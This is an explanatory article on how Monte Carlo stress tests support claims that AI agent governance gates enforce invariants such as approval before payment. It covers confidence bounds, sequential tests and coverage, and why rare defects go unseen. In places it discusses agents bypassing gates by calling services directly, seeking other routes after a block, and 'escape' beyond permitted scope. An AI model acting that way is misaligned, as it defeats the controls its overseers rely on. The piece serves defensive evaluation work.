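# Monte Carlo stress testing of AI agent governance invariants: what randomised trajectories can and cannot show

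## Agents, governance layers and the invariants under test

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that pursues a task by choosing actions and executing them through tools, such as querying a database, running code, sending an email or paying an invoice. Organisations that give agents such tools generally add a governance layer, which is software that controls which proposed actions may run and that records, limits or stops them. This layer is meant to enforce certain rules whatever the agent proposes, for example that no payment goes out without an approval.

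Developers often use a Monte Carlo stress test to support the claim that such a rule always holds. They generate many runs at random, often under faults or pressure, and count the runs that break the rule. The number of cases can be large. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), which presents a governance system for enterprise agents, reports a benchmark of 60,000 synthetic cases, 2,000 for each of 30 random seeds. How well a count from such a test supports the claim depends on details that the count doesn't include, starting with what happens in a single run.

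### The loop and the gate

An agent works in a loop. The language model reads the task and the history so far and proposes an action, such as a call to a payment tool with a supplier and an amount. The governance layer's gate then allows or blocks the call. If the gate allows it, the tool executes the call and returns a result, such as a confirmation, a row of data or an error message. This result is added to the history, which the model uses to propose its next action. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, describe agents as reactive systems in which this feedback loop can run for dozens or hundreds of steps. Because language models sample their output, the same task can lead to a different sequence of actions each time.

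The gate has to decide whether to allow a call before anyone knows the result. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), a framework for testing such gates, the gate receives the user's request, the proposed call, the policy, the visible state before the action and the tool's description. A call can break the policy in three ways: the policy forbids the tool, a condition on the tool's use does not hold, or the call touches a resource the agent has no right to. The test cases concentrate on conditions and resources, and every violating call uses a permitted tool, so the tool's name does not reveal the violation. In purchasing, the gate likewise has to check whether each payment already has an approval, because it cannot ban the payment tool when the agent's job is to pay suppliers.

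### Rules about sequences

Whether a payment was approved depends on what happened earlier in the run, so checking for approval requires looking at the trajectory, the ordered record of states, actions and results in one run of an agent. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents: Policies on Paths* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) centres on this point. In its example, a database read and an external email are each innocuous, but a read followed by an email may be a leak, and inspecting either step alone will not reveal it.

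Kaptein and colleagues formalise a policy as a function π(A, P, a, Σ) that gives the probability that executing the proposed action a would violate the policy. A is the agent's identity, P is its path so far, and Σ is a record shared by all the organisation's agents, for example of which agents have read data from one side of an information barrier. They require the function to be deterministic so that an auditor with the same inputs can reproduce the decision.

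Ordinary access control looks weaker by comparison because it uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. It can take the email tool away, but it cannot forbid an email only after a certain read. A prompt instruction such as "never pay without approval" also looks weaker because it is not a policy function. It makes the agent propose forbidden actions less often, but it does not block the ones the agent still proposes.

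A gate can avoid rereading the whole path at every step by keeping a small set of running values. Kaptein and colleagues suggest the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has read, the number of steps, and whether an approval has occurred. A rule about sequences then becomes a condition on the current state, provided the state records the right information, which is easy to get wrong. Their sample policy for high-risk agents flags an external action if no human approval appears in the path, so it would allow the action even if a manager had since withdrawn the approval. That is acceptable in a sketch, but a purchasing system needs to check whether an approval is still in force.

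Their paper is conceptual and has no experiments, and two of its three authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing a policy engine of this kind. They acknowledge the weakest point, which is that an agent that can write and run code may call a payment service directly and bypass the gate. Complete interception is therefore "an architectural assumption, not a proven invariant". Stronger-sounding results rely on the same assumption. For example, *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) offers a proof that no request bypasses its governance pipeline, but the proof assumes an architecture with exactly one channel to execution. A stress test also makes this assumption without testing it if its simulated agent can reach its tools only through the gate.

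### What makes a rule an invariant

A trajectory is a series of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. A condition I is an invariant of a system if it holds in the state sₜ at every step t of every trajectory the system can produce. A single state in which I fails is enough to refute the claim that I is an invariant, but observing trajectories in which I always holds establishes the claim only if they include all possible trajectories.

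Invariants are what computer scientists call safety properties. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the standard definition, under which any execution that breaks a safety property has a finite opening part after which no continuation could satisfy the property. Such rules are testable because a finite run is enough to show a violation. Once an unapproved payment has gone out, for example, the violation appears in the log at a particular step, and nothing that follows can undo it.

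Alpern and Schneider call a requirement that something eventually happens a liveness property. No finite run can refute such a requirement. If every request for approval must eventually get an answer, for example, the answer could still come however long a run has gone on without one. Testers usually add a deadline to make the requirement testable. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026), for instance, requires the system to detect a fault within a fixed number of steps and to act on it within a further fixed number. A run can violate a rule of this form at an identifiable point.

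*Temporal Properties*, a page of Learn TLA+'s specification-language tutorial, explains that a crash can never break an invariant, because only a bad state breaks one and a crashed system stays in the state it was in. For the same reason, an agent that does nothing never breaks an invariant.

A rate target is a third kind of claim. Kaptein and colleagues ask an organisation to keep the expected number of policy-violating tasks below a budget B, and give B = 0.1 as an example. A single violation is compatible with that budget but would refute an invariant. A Monte Carlo test provides evidence about rates. If it finds no violations, statistics can put an upper bound on the violation rate but cannot show that the rate is zero, so the test cannot establish the "always" that developers want to claim.

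Code cannot check some rules, such as whether a message to a supplier is misleading, from the recorded state. Huo and colleagues call the general difficulty the test oracle problem: many agent tasks have several acceptable outputs, and which ones are acceptable may depend on the context and the reader. Evaluators then use human or model judges. *Reliable Before Profitable* (Mao, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that write trading strategies, has two language models assess each result against a rubric and a third settle disagreements that could change the outcome. This procedure is reasonable, but its verdicts reflect the judges' errors as well as the agent's. The word "invariant" is best kept for conditions that code can evaluate from the recorded state.

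### Four typical invariants

The most common rule is that an approval must precede an action. *CFAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents in construction finance, has 278 test instances in which the agent should check and prepare a payment, a payroll run, a signature or a filing, but not execute it. An agent that executes the step fails the task, even if the payment was otherwise correct.

A spending cap must hold at every step, including those before payments have settled. *Guardrailed Meta-Agent Loops* (Ma and Wu, 2026) applies such a cap to simulated computing time. At every point in the ledger, the hours already charged plus the hours of unfinished work must stay within the budget. Suppose a purchasing agent with a cap of 1,000 euros places an order for 700 and then another for 700 before the first has settled. The agent has now committed 1,400, but a check that counts only settled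 payments would miss the breach. If the agent later cancels one of the orders, the final total is 700, so a check run only at the end would miss it too.

The rule that an agent must not widen its own permissions has stricter and looser versions. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes an agent runtime that may tighten its own policy automatically, but a person must merge any change that loosens it. Ma and Wu use a stricter version, in which the policy is fixed for the whole run. The model's output cannot write to the policy, and before each stage the software compares the policy's hash, a short digital fingerprint, with the recorded one.

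The last of the four invariants is that no action follows a stop order. Soni defines this using the runtime's clock, requiring that the agent perform no action in any *later* tick after a pause or kill takes effect, so an action in the same tick as the order does not count as a violation. Such an action may be harmless if the agent sends emails but harmful if it moves money, so the invariant has to specify these details before anyone counts violations.

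### The parts of a Monte Carlo stress test

Paduraru and colleagues describe a method for such a test but report no results. Each run takes a task, a system configuration, a seed and a schedule of disturbances, such as timeouts, stale data or planted instructions, and produces one trajectory.

The generator draws the tasks and disturbances, and also the agent's actions when the agent is scripted. Its probabilities define the test distribution, and every figure from the test is relative to that distribution.

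The system under test is both the agent and its governance layer, since together they determine which actions execute. This choice greatly affects how to interpret the count.

The seed fixes the random choices so that a developer can repeat a run that went wrong. The seed may be enough for a scripted agent, but it usually isn't for one that uses a language model and live services, so Paduraru and colleagues also store the tool outputs, the retrieved documents and the fault schedule.

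A checker then decides whether the trajectory violated the invariant. It can check some rules from a single step, but for others, such as approval before payment, it needs the trajectory up to that step. The checker should determine independently whether an approval was in force. If it reads the same approval flag as the gate and that flag is wrong, the gate allows the violation and the checker records a clean run.

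Running N tasks with S seeds each gives N × S runs. The share of runs with at least one violation estimates the violation probability, which is the chance that a trajectory drawn from the test distribution violates the invariant. A run with three violations counts once. Some pass counts do not estimate this probability. For example, Ma and Wu inject crashes at a fixed list of points and report how many cases passed, and they warn that these counts are not probabilities of failure in deployment.

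### Attempts and escapes

A low violation count can occur because the agent rarely attempts the forbidden action, or because it attempts it often and the gate stops it. Let q be the probability that a run contains an unauthorised attempt and g the probability that the gate lets such an attempt through. If a run contains at most one attempt, the violation probability is q × g.

Suppose one agent attempts a violation in 1 run out of 1,000, behind a gate that lets through 1 attempt in 10. Another attempts one in 1 run out of 10, behind a gate that lets through 1 attempt in 1,000. Both systems have a violation probability of 1 in 10,000 per run, so a stress test that counts only violations cannot distinguish them. But if both agents are replaced with a new model that makes one attempt in every run, the first system fails in 1 run out of 10 and the second in 1 out of 1,000.

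A gate made of ordinary code does the same thing every time it is given the same state and the same proposal. For such a gate, g is the share of attempts, under the test distribution, that reach a case the gate handles wrongly. Changing the mix of attempts can therefore change g even when the gate stays the same.

Testers therefore need to count exposures, the occasions when the invariant could have been violated, such as an attempted payment without approval. Mao and colleagues observe that normal runs may never create the conditions a control exists to prevent. In their stress tests, they deliberately create an opportunity for a violation and count one only when saved evidence confirms it. Where the control concerns the agent's actions, they also record whether the agent took the opportunity.

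Without such records, a count of zero violations is hard to interpret. *Jev-Guard* (2026) compares its own gate with a separate language model that rules on each action. Runs with either gate had no completed attacks and no detected violations, and the paper rightly concludes that this result cannot be attributed to either gate. Its checker also covered only 48 of the 64 attack tasks, so the other 16 count as unknown rather than safe.

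A gate can also change the number of exposures by changing how much the agent does. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into gates, reports the number of actions alongside the violations. On its airline tasks, the agent executed 0.46 state-changing calls per simulation with the gate and 1.41 without it. It still completed more tasks with the gate, because two thirds of the calls it made without one were violations. The number of actions also matters when comparing agents. On the same tasks, this agent and one built on a Llama model both had 0.01 violations per simulation with the gate, but the Llama agent made only 0.11 state-changing calls. It therefore had roughly 9 violations per 100 calls, against about 2 for the other agent, a difference too large for rounding to explain. Paduraru and colleagues likewise want the share of blocked actions reported separately from the share of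 runs with a violation.

### A purchasing agent with two defects

In an invented example, a purchasing agent's run has 20 steps. At each step the generator draws one of ten equally likely events, independently of the earlier steps: *approve*, *revoke*, *pay*, *request a quote*, *compare offers*, *change supplier*, *change quantity*, *check the budget*, *message the supplier* and *file a receipt*. No approval is in force at the start. An *approve* event puts one in force until the next *revoke*, regardless of how many payments occur in between. Each *pay* event proposes a payment to the gate, which should block it if no approval is in force.

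The invariant is that a payment executes only if an approval is in force. Every *pay* proposed without one is an exposure. The generator, not a language model, produces these proposals, so the test distribution fixes how often they occur and only the gate's behaviour is under test.

Defect A lets an unapproved payment through only when *approve*, *revoke* and *pay* occur on consecutive steps, in that order. A real system might have this fault if the gate were still saving the approval when the revocation arrived, and needed one more step to correct the record.

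A gate with defect B lets an unapproved payment through only when six different events occur on consecutive steps in one particular order, for example *approve*, *change supplier*, *revoke*, *change quantity*, *check the budget*, *pay*.

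## What a number of clean runs establishes

Suppose a developer runs the purchasing agent 10,000 times and the checker finds no violations. Let p be the probability that a run contains a violation, and assume for now that p is the same for every run and that the runs are independent. The probability that all n runs in a suite are clean is then (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.00001, a suite of 10,000 runs is clean about 90% of the time. A developer can therefore expect a clean suite both from an agent that never breaks the rule and, usually, from one that breaks it in an average of one run per 100,000.

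### The rule of three

A clean suite does count against larger values of p. If p were 0.001, only about one suite of 10,000 runs in 22,000 would be clean. The usual bound is the value of p at which a clean suite would happen 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 10,000 clean runs this is about 0.0003, which still allows up to 300 violations in a million runs.

Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/n, which doctors know as the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. The advice goes back to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. According to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling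 design* (2026), that article's main point was that seeing no events does not justify concluding that there is no risk.

| Clean runs | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n | Violations per million runs the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.259 | 0.3 | 259,000 |
| 100 | 0.0295 | 0.03 | 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.00299 | 0.003 | 2,990 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002995 | 0.0003 | 300 |
| 60,000 | 0.0000499 | 0.00005 | 50 |

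The exact formula is a special case of the Clopper-Pearson interval, the standard exact interval for a proportion. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) uses the same interval to set a lower bound on the success rate of agent missions. It proves that the bound holds at the stated confidence for any number of missions, provided they are independent and identically distributed. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side, so its upper end after a clean suite is about 3.7/n. A single violation shows that the rule is not an invariant, and it raises the one-sided bound to about 4.7/n. Two violations raise it to about 6.3/n.

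The 95% means that if many developers each test a system and compute the bound, at least 95% of them will get a number no lower than their system's true p. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which derives the same formula for false alerts from a detector of AI-written text, warns that the result is not a probability distribution for the error rate. So a developer can't read the bound as a 95% chance that p is below 0.0003. Calculating that chance would require assumptions about which values of p were plausible before the test.

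The same formula works for exposures. If only 40 of the 10,000 runs contained an attempt to pay without approval, one in each, and the gate blocked them all, the upper bound on the share of attempts that get through is 7.2%. The bound of 0.0003 per run still holds, but it mostly reflects how rarely the generator produced an attempt.

Some tests have no real exposures. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, discusses an experiment that found no unauthorised tool call in 840 trajectories. The test software blocked the prohibited tools, so, as Bouke points out, no violation could have appeared however often the agents tried. The formula would still give a bound of 0.36%.

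Developers usually check several invariants in the same runs. Adding separate bounds of 0.0003 for four invariants gives a needlessly high bound of 0.0012 on the probability that a run violates at least one. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes the general point that the rule's overestimates compound when analysts combine probabilities. Counting the runs that violate any of the four is better. If there are none in 10,000, the bound is still 0.0003.

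### Zero plus or minus zero

Researchers often report an average over seeds with its standard error. If each of 50 seeds produces zero violations, both are zero, and the table shows 0.00 ± 0.00. The textbook 95% interval (the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) then runs from zero to zero.

A 95% confidence interval has to contain the true value in at least 95% of suites, whatever that value is, and this interval does not. If p is 0.0001, a suite of 10,000 runs is clean 37% of the time, and every clean suite produces an interval that excludes p. If p is 0.00001, this happens about 90% of the time. The standard error measures how much the observed results varied, and it carries no information about an event that has not yet occurred.

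Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) measured a failure of this kind in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*. Their model had a high reward on a rare path, and they computed each nominal 95% interval from 500 runs. Only about 39% of the intervals contained the true average. A rare path with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would be consistent with this result, since 500 runs would miss it 61% of the time.

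No method based on the observed variance avoids this problem. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026), which concerns learning under cost limits, proves this by comparing two cost distributions that can produce the same constant sample. Suppose one system never violates a rule and another violates it with a small probability. If both produce n clean runs, their data are identical, so any valid interval must allow for the second system's violation probability. In the proof, the critical probability is 1 − δ^(1/n), where δ is the permitted chance of error. With δ = 0.05, this is the same exact bound as before.

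### Statistical model checking

Computer scientists have studied the same calculation since the early 2000s under the name statistical model checking, which tests a property of a probabilistic system by sampling its runs. It gives the same kind of evidence as a Monte Carlo stress test, because it does not search every reachable state of a formal model as ordinary model checking does.

*Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) lists the method's advantages: it needs only an executable system, and it works even when the number of states is infinite. The main restriction is that every choice in the system must have a probability. The choices made by an agent's users and attackers have no obvious probabilities, so the tester has to assign them, and the result depends on the values assigned.

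*Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, 2026) connected the statistical model checker MultiVeStA to a simulation of neighbourhood segregation in which one simulated resident used a language model to classify its neighbours. The analysis found no change in the simulation's behaviour compared with the original rule-based resident, but a large increase in running time. MultiVeStA needs only to reset the simulation with a seed, advance it by one step and read a value. Test software for a governance layer could provide the same three operations, with the invariant as the value to read.

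*Monte Carlo Methods for Process Algebra* (Grosu and Smolka, 2005) works out how many runs to sample. Their method, which they first presented in *Monte Carlo model checking* (2005), samples random walks through a finite system, ending each walk when it returns to a state it has already visited. The resulting path, a stem leading into a loop, represents an endless run, so the method can test liveness properties as well as invariants. It stops if a sampled path violates the property and returns that path as a counterexample.

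To choose the number of samples, they assume that a random path violates the property with probability at least ε and ask how many samples reduce the chance of missing every violation to δ. Setting (1 − ε)^n = δ gives

n = ln(δ) / ln(1 − ε).

For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, n rounds up to 2,995. This is the rule of three again, solved for the number of runs. In one of the paper's small examples, one of the four possible paths violates the property, and it has probability 1/8. Setting ε to 1/8 gives 23 runs for the same δ.

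Their description of the algorithm ends by mistakenly stating that, with probability less than δ, the violation probability p exceeds ε. The derivation instead shows that if p is at least ε, the chance of n clean samples is at most δ. The first statement would again require a prior on p.

Estimating a rate takes many more runs than bounding it after a clean suite. Suppose a developer wants an estimate within ε of the true rate, in either direction, with probability at least 1 − δ. The Chernoff-Hoeffding bound, which Budde and colleagues call the Okamoto bound, guarantees this with

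n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

runs. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 that is 18,445. Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval instead, which needs at most 9,701 runs for the same precision.

Because ε is squared, the number of runs the Chernoff-Hoeffding approach requires grows quickly as events become rarer. Estimating p to within 0.0001 would take about 184 million runs, while 29,956 clean runs are enough to bound p below 0.0001. The formula requires more runs than this case needs because it must hold for every possible rate, including those near one half, where results vary most.

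### Sequential tests

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which Younes and Simmons brought into statistical model checking, lets a developer stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient. The developer chooses an acceptable violation rate, say 0.0001, and a higher, unacceptable one, say 0.001. After each run, the test divides the probability of the results so far at the higher rate by their probability at the lower rate.

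A clean run multiplies this ratio by about 0.9991 and a violation multiplies it by 10. With a 5% error probability on each side, the test accepts the lower rate once the ratio falls to 0.053 and the higher rate once it reaches 19. If every run is clean, the test stops after 3,270 runs. Offsetting each violation takes about 2,557 further clean runs, and two violations within the first 1,846 runs are enough to make the test accept the higher rate. If the true rate lies between the two, the test may accept either one. Wald's stopping values are approximations, and here they guarantee error probabilities of at most 5.3% instead of 5%.

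This flexibility helps with a rate target but adds almost nothing for an invariant. Legay and Delahaye note that the sequential test reduces to a fixed number of runs when the threshold is zero or one. If the only acceptable violation rate is zero, the first violation ends the test, and Grosu and Smolka's formula gives the number of clean runs needed.

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, applies sequential tests and confidence intervals to agents and adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", for when there are too few results to tell whether the agent meets the target. For example, against a required pass rate of 85%, 45 passes out of 50 are inconclusive, but 180 out of 200 are a pass. The third verdict is sensible because a test that is too short should not count as a pass. The framework mainly uses the Wilson interval, which Budde and colleagues class as unsound because its real coverage falls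 below the stated level for some rates. This matters little when no run fails, because the interval's upper end for the failure rate is then about 3.8/n, slightly above the exact two-sided value.

### When 10,000 runs are worth fewer

The bound assumes independent trials, and this assumption fails most obviously when a developer counts steps instead of runs. Steps in one run share a task, a history and often an earlier mistake. Survey statisticians handle such clusters with the design effect, approximately 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of steps per run and ρ is the correlation between steps in the same run. With 50 seeds, one run of 1,000 steps per seed and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 50.95, so the 50,000 steps provide about as much information as 980 independent ones. The rule of three then gives a bound of about 0.003 per step, compared with 0.00006 if the developer ignores the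 correlation.

Even the corrected figure is only a rough guide, because the design effect describes the variance of an average rather than a count of zero, and a test with no violations provides no data for estimating how violations are correlated. It is safer to treat each of the 50 runs as one observation, which gives an upper bound of 5.8% on the probability that a run contains a violation.

Whole runs can also depend on one another. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* gives shared authorship and shared prompt lineage as reasons its documents might not be independent, and the same applies to test tasks written from one template. A seed that only starts the random-number generator creates no dependence. But if 100 tasks run with 100 seeds each and the task largely determines whether a violation is possible, the 10,000 runs provide little more evidence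 about untested tasks than 100 runs would.

The count has to restart after a fix. Suppose the agent completes 6,000 clean runs, violates the rule on the next one, and then completes 4,000 clean runs after the developer repairs the gate. The bound for the repaired system is 3/4,000, or 0.00075, because the first 6,000 runs tested different software. The new runs also need new seeds. Repeating the failed run shows whether the repair works in that case, but the case is no longer a random sample because the developer wrote the repair with it in mind. The count also restarts when the prompt or language model changes.

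Stopping when the result looks good biases the result. Suppose the true p is 0.001 and the developer tests in suites of 2,995 runs. Each suite has a 5% chance of being clean. A developer who blames every failure on the test set-up and starts again has a 40% chance of seeing a clean suite within ten attempts. Reporting only that suite, with a bound of 0.001 at 95% confidence, would be seriously misleading.

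In a subtler version, the developer keeps all the data but recomputes the exact bound after each run and stops once it falls below 0.001. This can happen after 2,995 runs with no violations, about 4,740 with one, or about 6,290 with two. If the system's true violation rate is 0.001, the chance of stopping at one of these points is about 9%, not 5%, and allowing more violations would raise it further. Budde and colleagues explain that such procedures are unsound because the estimate and the apparent precision are correlated. In their survey of statistical model checking tools, ten let the precision determine the number of runs, and only two of those used a sound method for probabilities by default.

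A checker that misses violations weakens the bound. If it detects a violating run with probability s, the test bounds p × s, so the bound on p is the usual one divided by s. A checker that catches half of all violating runs raises a bound of 0.0003 to 0.0006. For the same reason, the medical guidance *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* calls for checking, when a trial reports zero events, how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they followed and for how long.

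A developer can estimate s with seeded defects, which are faults inserted on purpose to test whether the checker detects the violations they cause. If the checker detects 20 out of 20 independent violations, the exact lower bound on s is 86%, and 10,000 clean runs then bound p at about 0.00035. Either bound could be wrong, so the combined confidence is guaranteed only to be at least 90%. The calculation also assumes that real violations are as easy to detect as the inserted ones. If the checker cannot detect a certain kind of violation, s is zero for that kind and no number of clean runs can bound how often it occurs.

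### Run length

A bound on the chance of a violation per run applies to runs of the length tested. The hazard is the chance of a violation at a given step if none has occurred before. With a constant hazard of 0.01% per step, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.9999^20, or 0.2%, over 20 steps, but 9.5% over 1,000 steps. If 10,000 clean runs of 20 steps give a bound of 0.03% per run, and the hazard is constant, that bound still allows a violation in 1.5% of runs of 1,000 steps.

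This calculation assumes that nothing else ends the run. Bouke models an agent that makes repeated attempts at a task, each of which may end in approved completion, a safe stop or an escape, meaning an effect outside the agent's permitted scope. Otherwise the agent tries again until it exhausts its budget of K attempts. Write e_t for the hazard of escape at attempt t and h_t for the hazard of any ending. The probability of escape within the budget is the sum, over t from 1 to K, of

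e_t × (1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_(t−1)).

Each term is the chance that the run survives to attempt t and then ends in an escape. When the hazards are constant, the sum simplifies to (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K].

In Bouke's example, with ten attempts and equal hazards of escape and completion, the probability of escape is 9.2% if both hazards are 0.01 and 44.6% if both are 0.10. With an unlimited budget, it is 50% in both cases. Completion can also keep the risk low. An agent with an escape hazard of 0.0001 per step and a completion hazard of 0.01 would escape in just under 1% of runs, even with an unlimited budget.

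The constant-hazard formula also gives the largest budget that keeps the risk within a chosen tolerance. With both hazards at 0.01 and a tolerance of 5%, the limit is five attempts. Bouke warns that such a limit may not carry over from one budget to another, because an agent that knows how many attempts remain may behave differently.

Hazards can also change during a run because the chance of an out-of-scope attempt, and the chance that it gets through, can depend on what has already happened. An agent may look for another route after the gate blocks it, or lose an instruction when the software shortens a long history. Only runs that continue past such a change can reveal it. For example, if a hazard is zero for the first 50 steps and 0.001 per step afterwards, 20-step tests will always be clean, but 61% of 1,000-step runs will contain a violation.

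A tester can estimate the probability of escape at each budget without assuming that the hazards are constant, provided the logs are detailed enough. Published evaluations rarely include that detail. Bouke examined 102 of them and found that 79 did not distinguish runs that ran out of budget from runs that failed, so readers cannot tell how many runs were still under way at each attempt.

Running more agents increases the risk of a violation in the same way as running one agent for longer. If each of 1,000 independent agents has a 0.03% chance of violating a rule, the chance that at least one violates it is about 26%. If the agents are not independent, that chance can be anywhere between 0.03% and 30%, according to Bouke's bounds.

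### Very low failure rates

For some systems, even one failure in a million runs would be too many. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) considers software that must not fail more than about once in a billion hours of operation. By the rule of three, showing this at 95% confidence requires three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years on one machine. Testing on many machines at once shortens this, but not nearly enough to make it practical.

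They also rejected the popular workaround of building several versions of the software and multiplying their failure rates. Two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail together extremely rarely if their failures were independent, but establishing that independence by testing is as hard as testing the combined system. The same argument applies to a developer who multiplies the miss rate of a gate by that of a second monitor.

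Faster computers have made very large numbers of runs practical for simple simulations. A scripted test that completes 1,000 runs per second can produce three billion in 35 days. With a language model in the loop, at one minute per run and 1,000 runs in parallel, the same number would take almost six years, and the price would be a further obstacle. In either case, the bound covers only the test distribution, and this limitation matters more as the claimed rate gets smaller.

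Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), using Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes their beliefs about p before the test, and updates it with the results. If the prior treats all values of p between zero and one as equally likely, then after n clean runs the chance that the next m are also clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 10,000 clean runs, the chance of another 10,000 is about one half.

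Bayesians reply that developers seldom start from ignorance. They may have reviewed the gate's code, or have years of records from an earlier version. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends putting such knowledge into the prior, and considers it "better to be candid than conservative". One reason is that supposedly neutral priors can disagree. After 10,000 clean runs, for example, the uniform prior gives a 95% upper limit of 0.0003, while the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives 0.00019.

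A simple form of the reply replaces 3/n with 3/(n + b), which Browne calls the Bayesian rule of three in a published comment on that paper. Here b is the number of clean runs that the earlier evidence is equivalent to. If b is 2,000, the developer needs 995 more clean runs, instead of 2,995, to bring the limit down to 0.001.

That credit is justified only if the earlier evidence comes from essentially the same system under the same conditions, with a checker that would have caught a violation. When the claimed failure rate is extremely low, nearly all the support for the claim has to come from the prior. For example, a developer who claims one failure in a billion runs after 10,000 clean ones needs a credit of almost three billion runs.

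A prior can also include some probability that the gate is perfect, which seems reasonable for a short piece of ordinary code. Suppose a developer puts that probability at 50%. If the alternative is a defect that shows up in 1 run in 1,000, then 10,000 clean runs raise the probability of a perfect gate to above 99.99%. If the alternative is a defect that shows up in 1 run in a million, the same runs raise it only to 50.25%. The conclusion therefore depends on the prior probability of rare defects, and clean runs provide little evidence about those.

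## Which violations random sampling misses

A suite can miss a defect because the runs that trigger it are rare, even when every run comes from the test distribution and the checker makes no mistakes. The probabilities are easy to calculate for the invented purchasing agent.

### Defects A and B in 10,000 runs

Defect A needs *approve*, *revoke* and *pay* on consecutive steps. Any three consecutive steps match with probability (1/10)³, or 0.001, and the sequence can start at 18 positions in a run of 20 steps. The chance that a run contains the sequence is 1.79%, slightly less than 18 × 0.001 because a run can contain it more than once. A suite of about 170 runs has a 95% chance of finding defect A, and a suite of 10,000 would contain about 179 runs with a violation.

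Defect B needs six particular events in a row. The sequence can start at 15 positions and has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring at each, so it appears in about 0.0015% of runs. Finding it with 95% probability takes about 200,000 runs, and a suite of 10,000 misses it about 86% of the time. A suite that found no violations would still give a correct upper bound of 0.0003 per run, which is 20 times the defect's actual probability. But if an organisation ran the agent a million times under the same conditions, it could expect about 15 runs with an unapproved payment.

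The 10,000 runs contain about 12,500 attempts to pay without approval, but only about one such attempt in 83,000 comes at the end of the six-event sequence. A gate with defect B would therefore probably block all 12,500, so counting exposures does not reveal the problem.

### Why the probability falls so quickly

If a defect needs k particular events in a row, and each step draws one of r equally likely events, the probability per run of L steps is about

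(L − k + 1) / r^k.

With ten event types, each additional required event makes a defect at least ten times rarer. It would take about 2.7 billion runs to have a 95% chance of finding a defect that needs ten events in a row, compared with 200,000 for defect B.

Narrow timing windows have the same effect. Suppose a gate fails only if a revocation arrives in a particular 50-millisecond interval, and the test sends one revocation at a random moment in a 60-second run. The chance of hitting the interval is about 1 in 1,200, so about 3,600 runs give a 95% chance of finding the defect. If a second message must independently hit another interval of the same length, the number of runs needed rises to 4.3 million.

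Random sampling also rarely produces combinations of independent faults, because their probabilities multiply. If three services each time out in 1% of runs, independently of one another, all three time out together in one run in a million. But a single network failure could stop all three at once, making the combination almost as common as one timeout. A generator that draws each timeout separately would then produce the combination far less often than it occurs in practice.

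Defect B is rare partly because it requires six events, and partly because they must occur in order with nothing in between. If other events could come in between, the six would appear in the right order in 1.1% of runs, about 750 times as often. Defects that depend only on the order of a few events are therefore much easier to find than defects that also require those events to be consecutive.

### Path coverage and state coverage

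Developers often report coverage alongside the number of runs. Coverage is the share of some stated set that a test suite has exercised, and it can be almost any figure, depending on the set. The purchasing agent has 10^20 possible sequences of 20 events, so 10,000 runs exercise at most one sequence in 10^16.

For state coverage, the obvious state to record is whether an approval is in force. Ten events can occur in each of the two states, which gives 20 combinations. The suite exercises each combination about 7,500 times or more, so state and transition coverage are both complete.

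Between these extremes, a tester can count how many of the possible short sequences the suite contains.

| Consecutive events | Possible sequences | Average appearances of each in 10,000 runs | Share that appears at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 180 | practically all |
| 4 | 10,000 | 17 | practically all |
| 5 | 100,000 | 1.6 | 80% |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 0.15 | 14% |
| 7 | 10,000,000 | 0.014 | 1.4% |

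The last column is also roughly the chance that the suite finds a defect triggered by one particular sequence of that length. So the suite is very reliable at finding defects that depend on up to four consecutive events, but poor at finding those that depend on six.

Complete state coverage misses defect B because the faulty gate has more states than the developer recorded. The gate fails only after the full sequence of six events, so it must in effect count how many of them have just occurred. If the developer also recorded this count, the suite would have an 80% chance of reaching every value from zero to five, but it would still usually miss the final payment that causes the violation. Transition coverage over these states would show that this last step was untested, but a developer who knew to record them would already have found the defect.

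Low path coverage is weak evidence against a gate. If the gate's decision depends only on whether an approval is in force, most of the 10^20 paths are equivalent, and a few runs test everything relevant. A correct gate and one with defect B have the same coverage of paths and of recorded states, so neither percentage measures safety.

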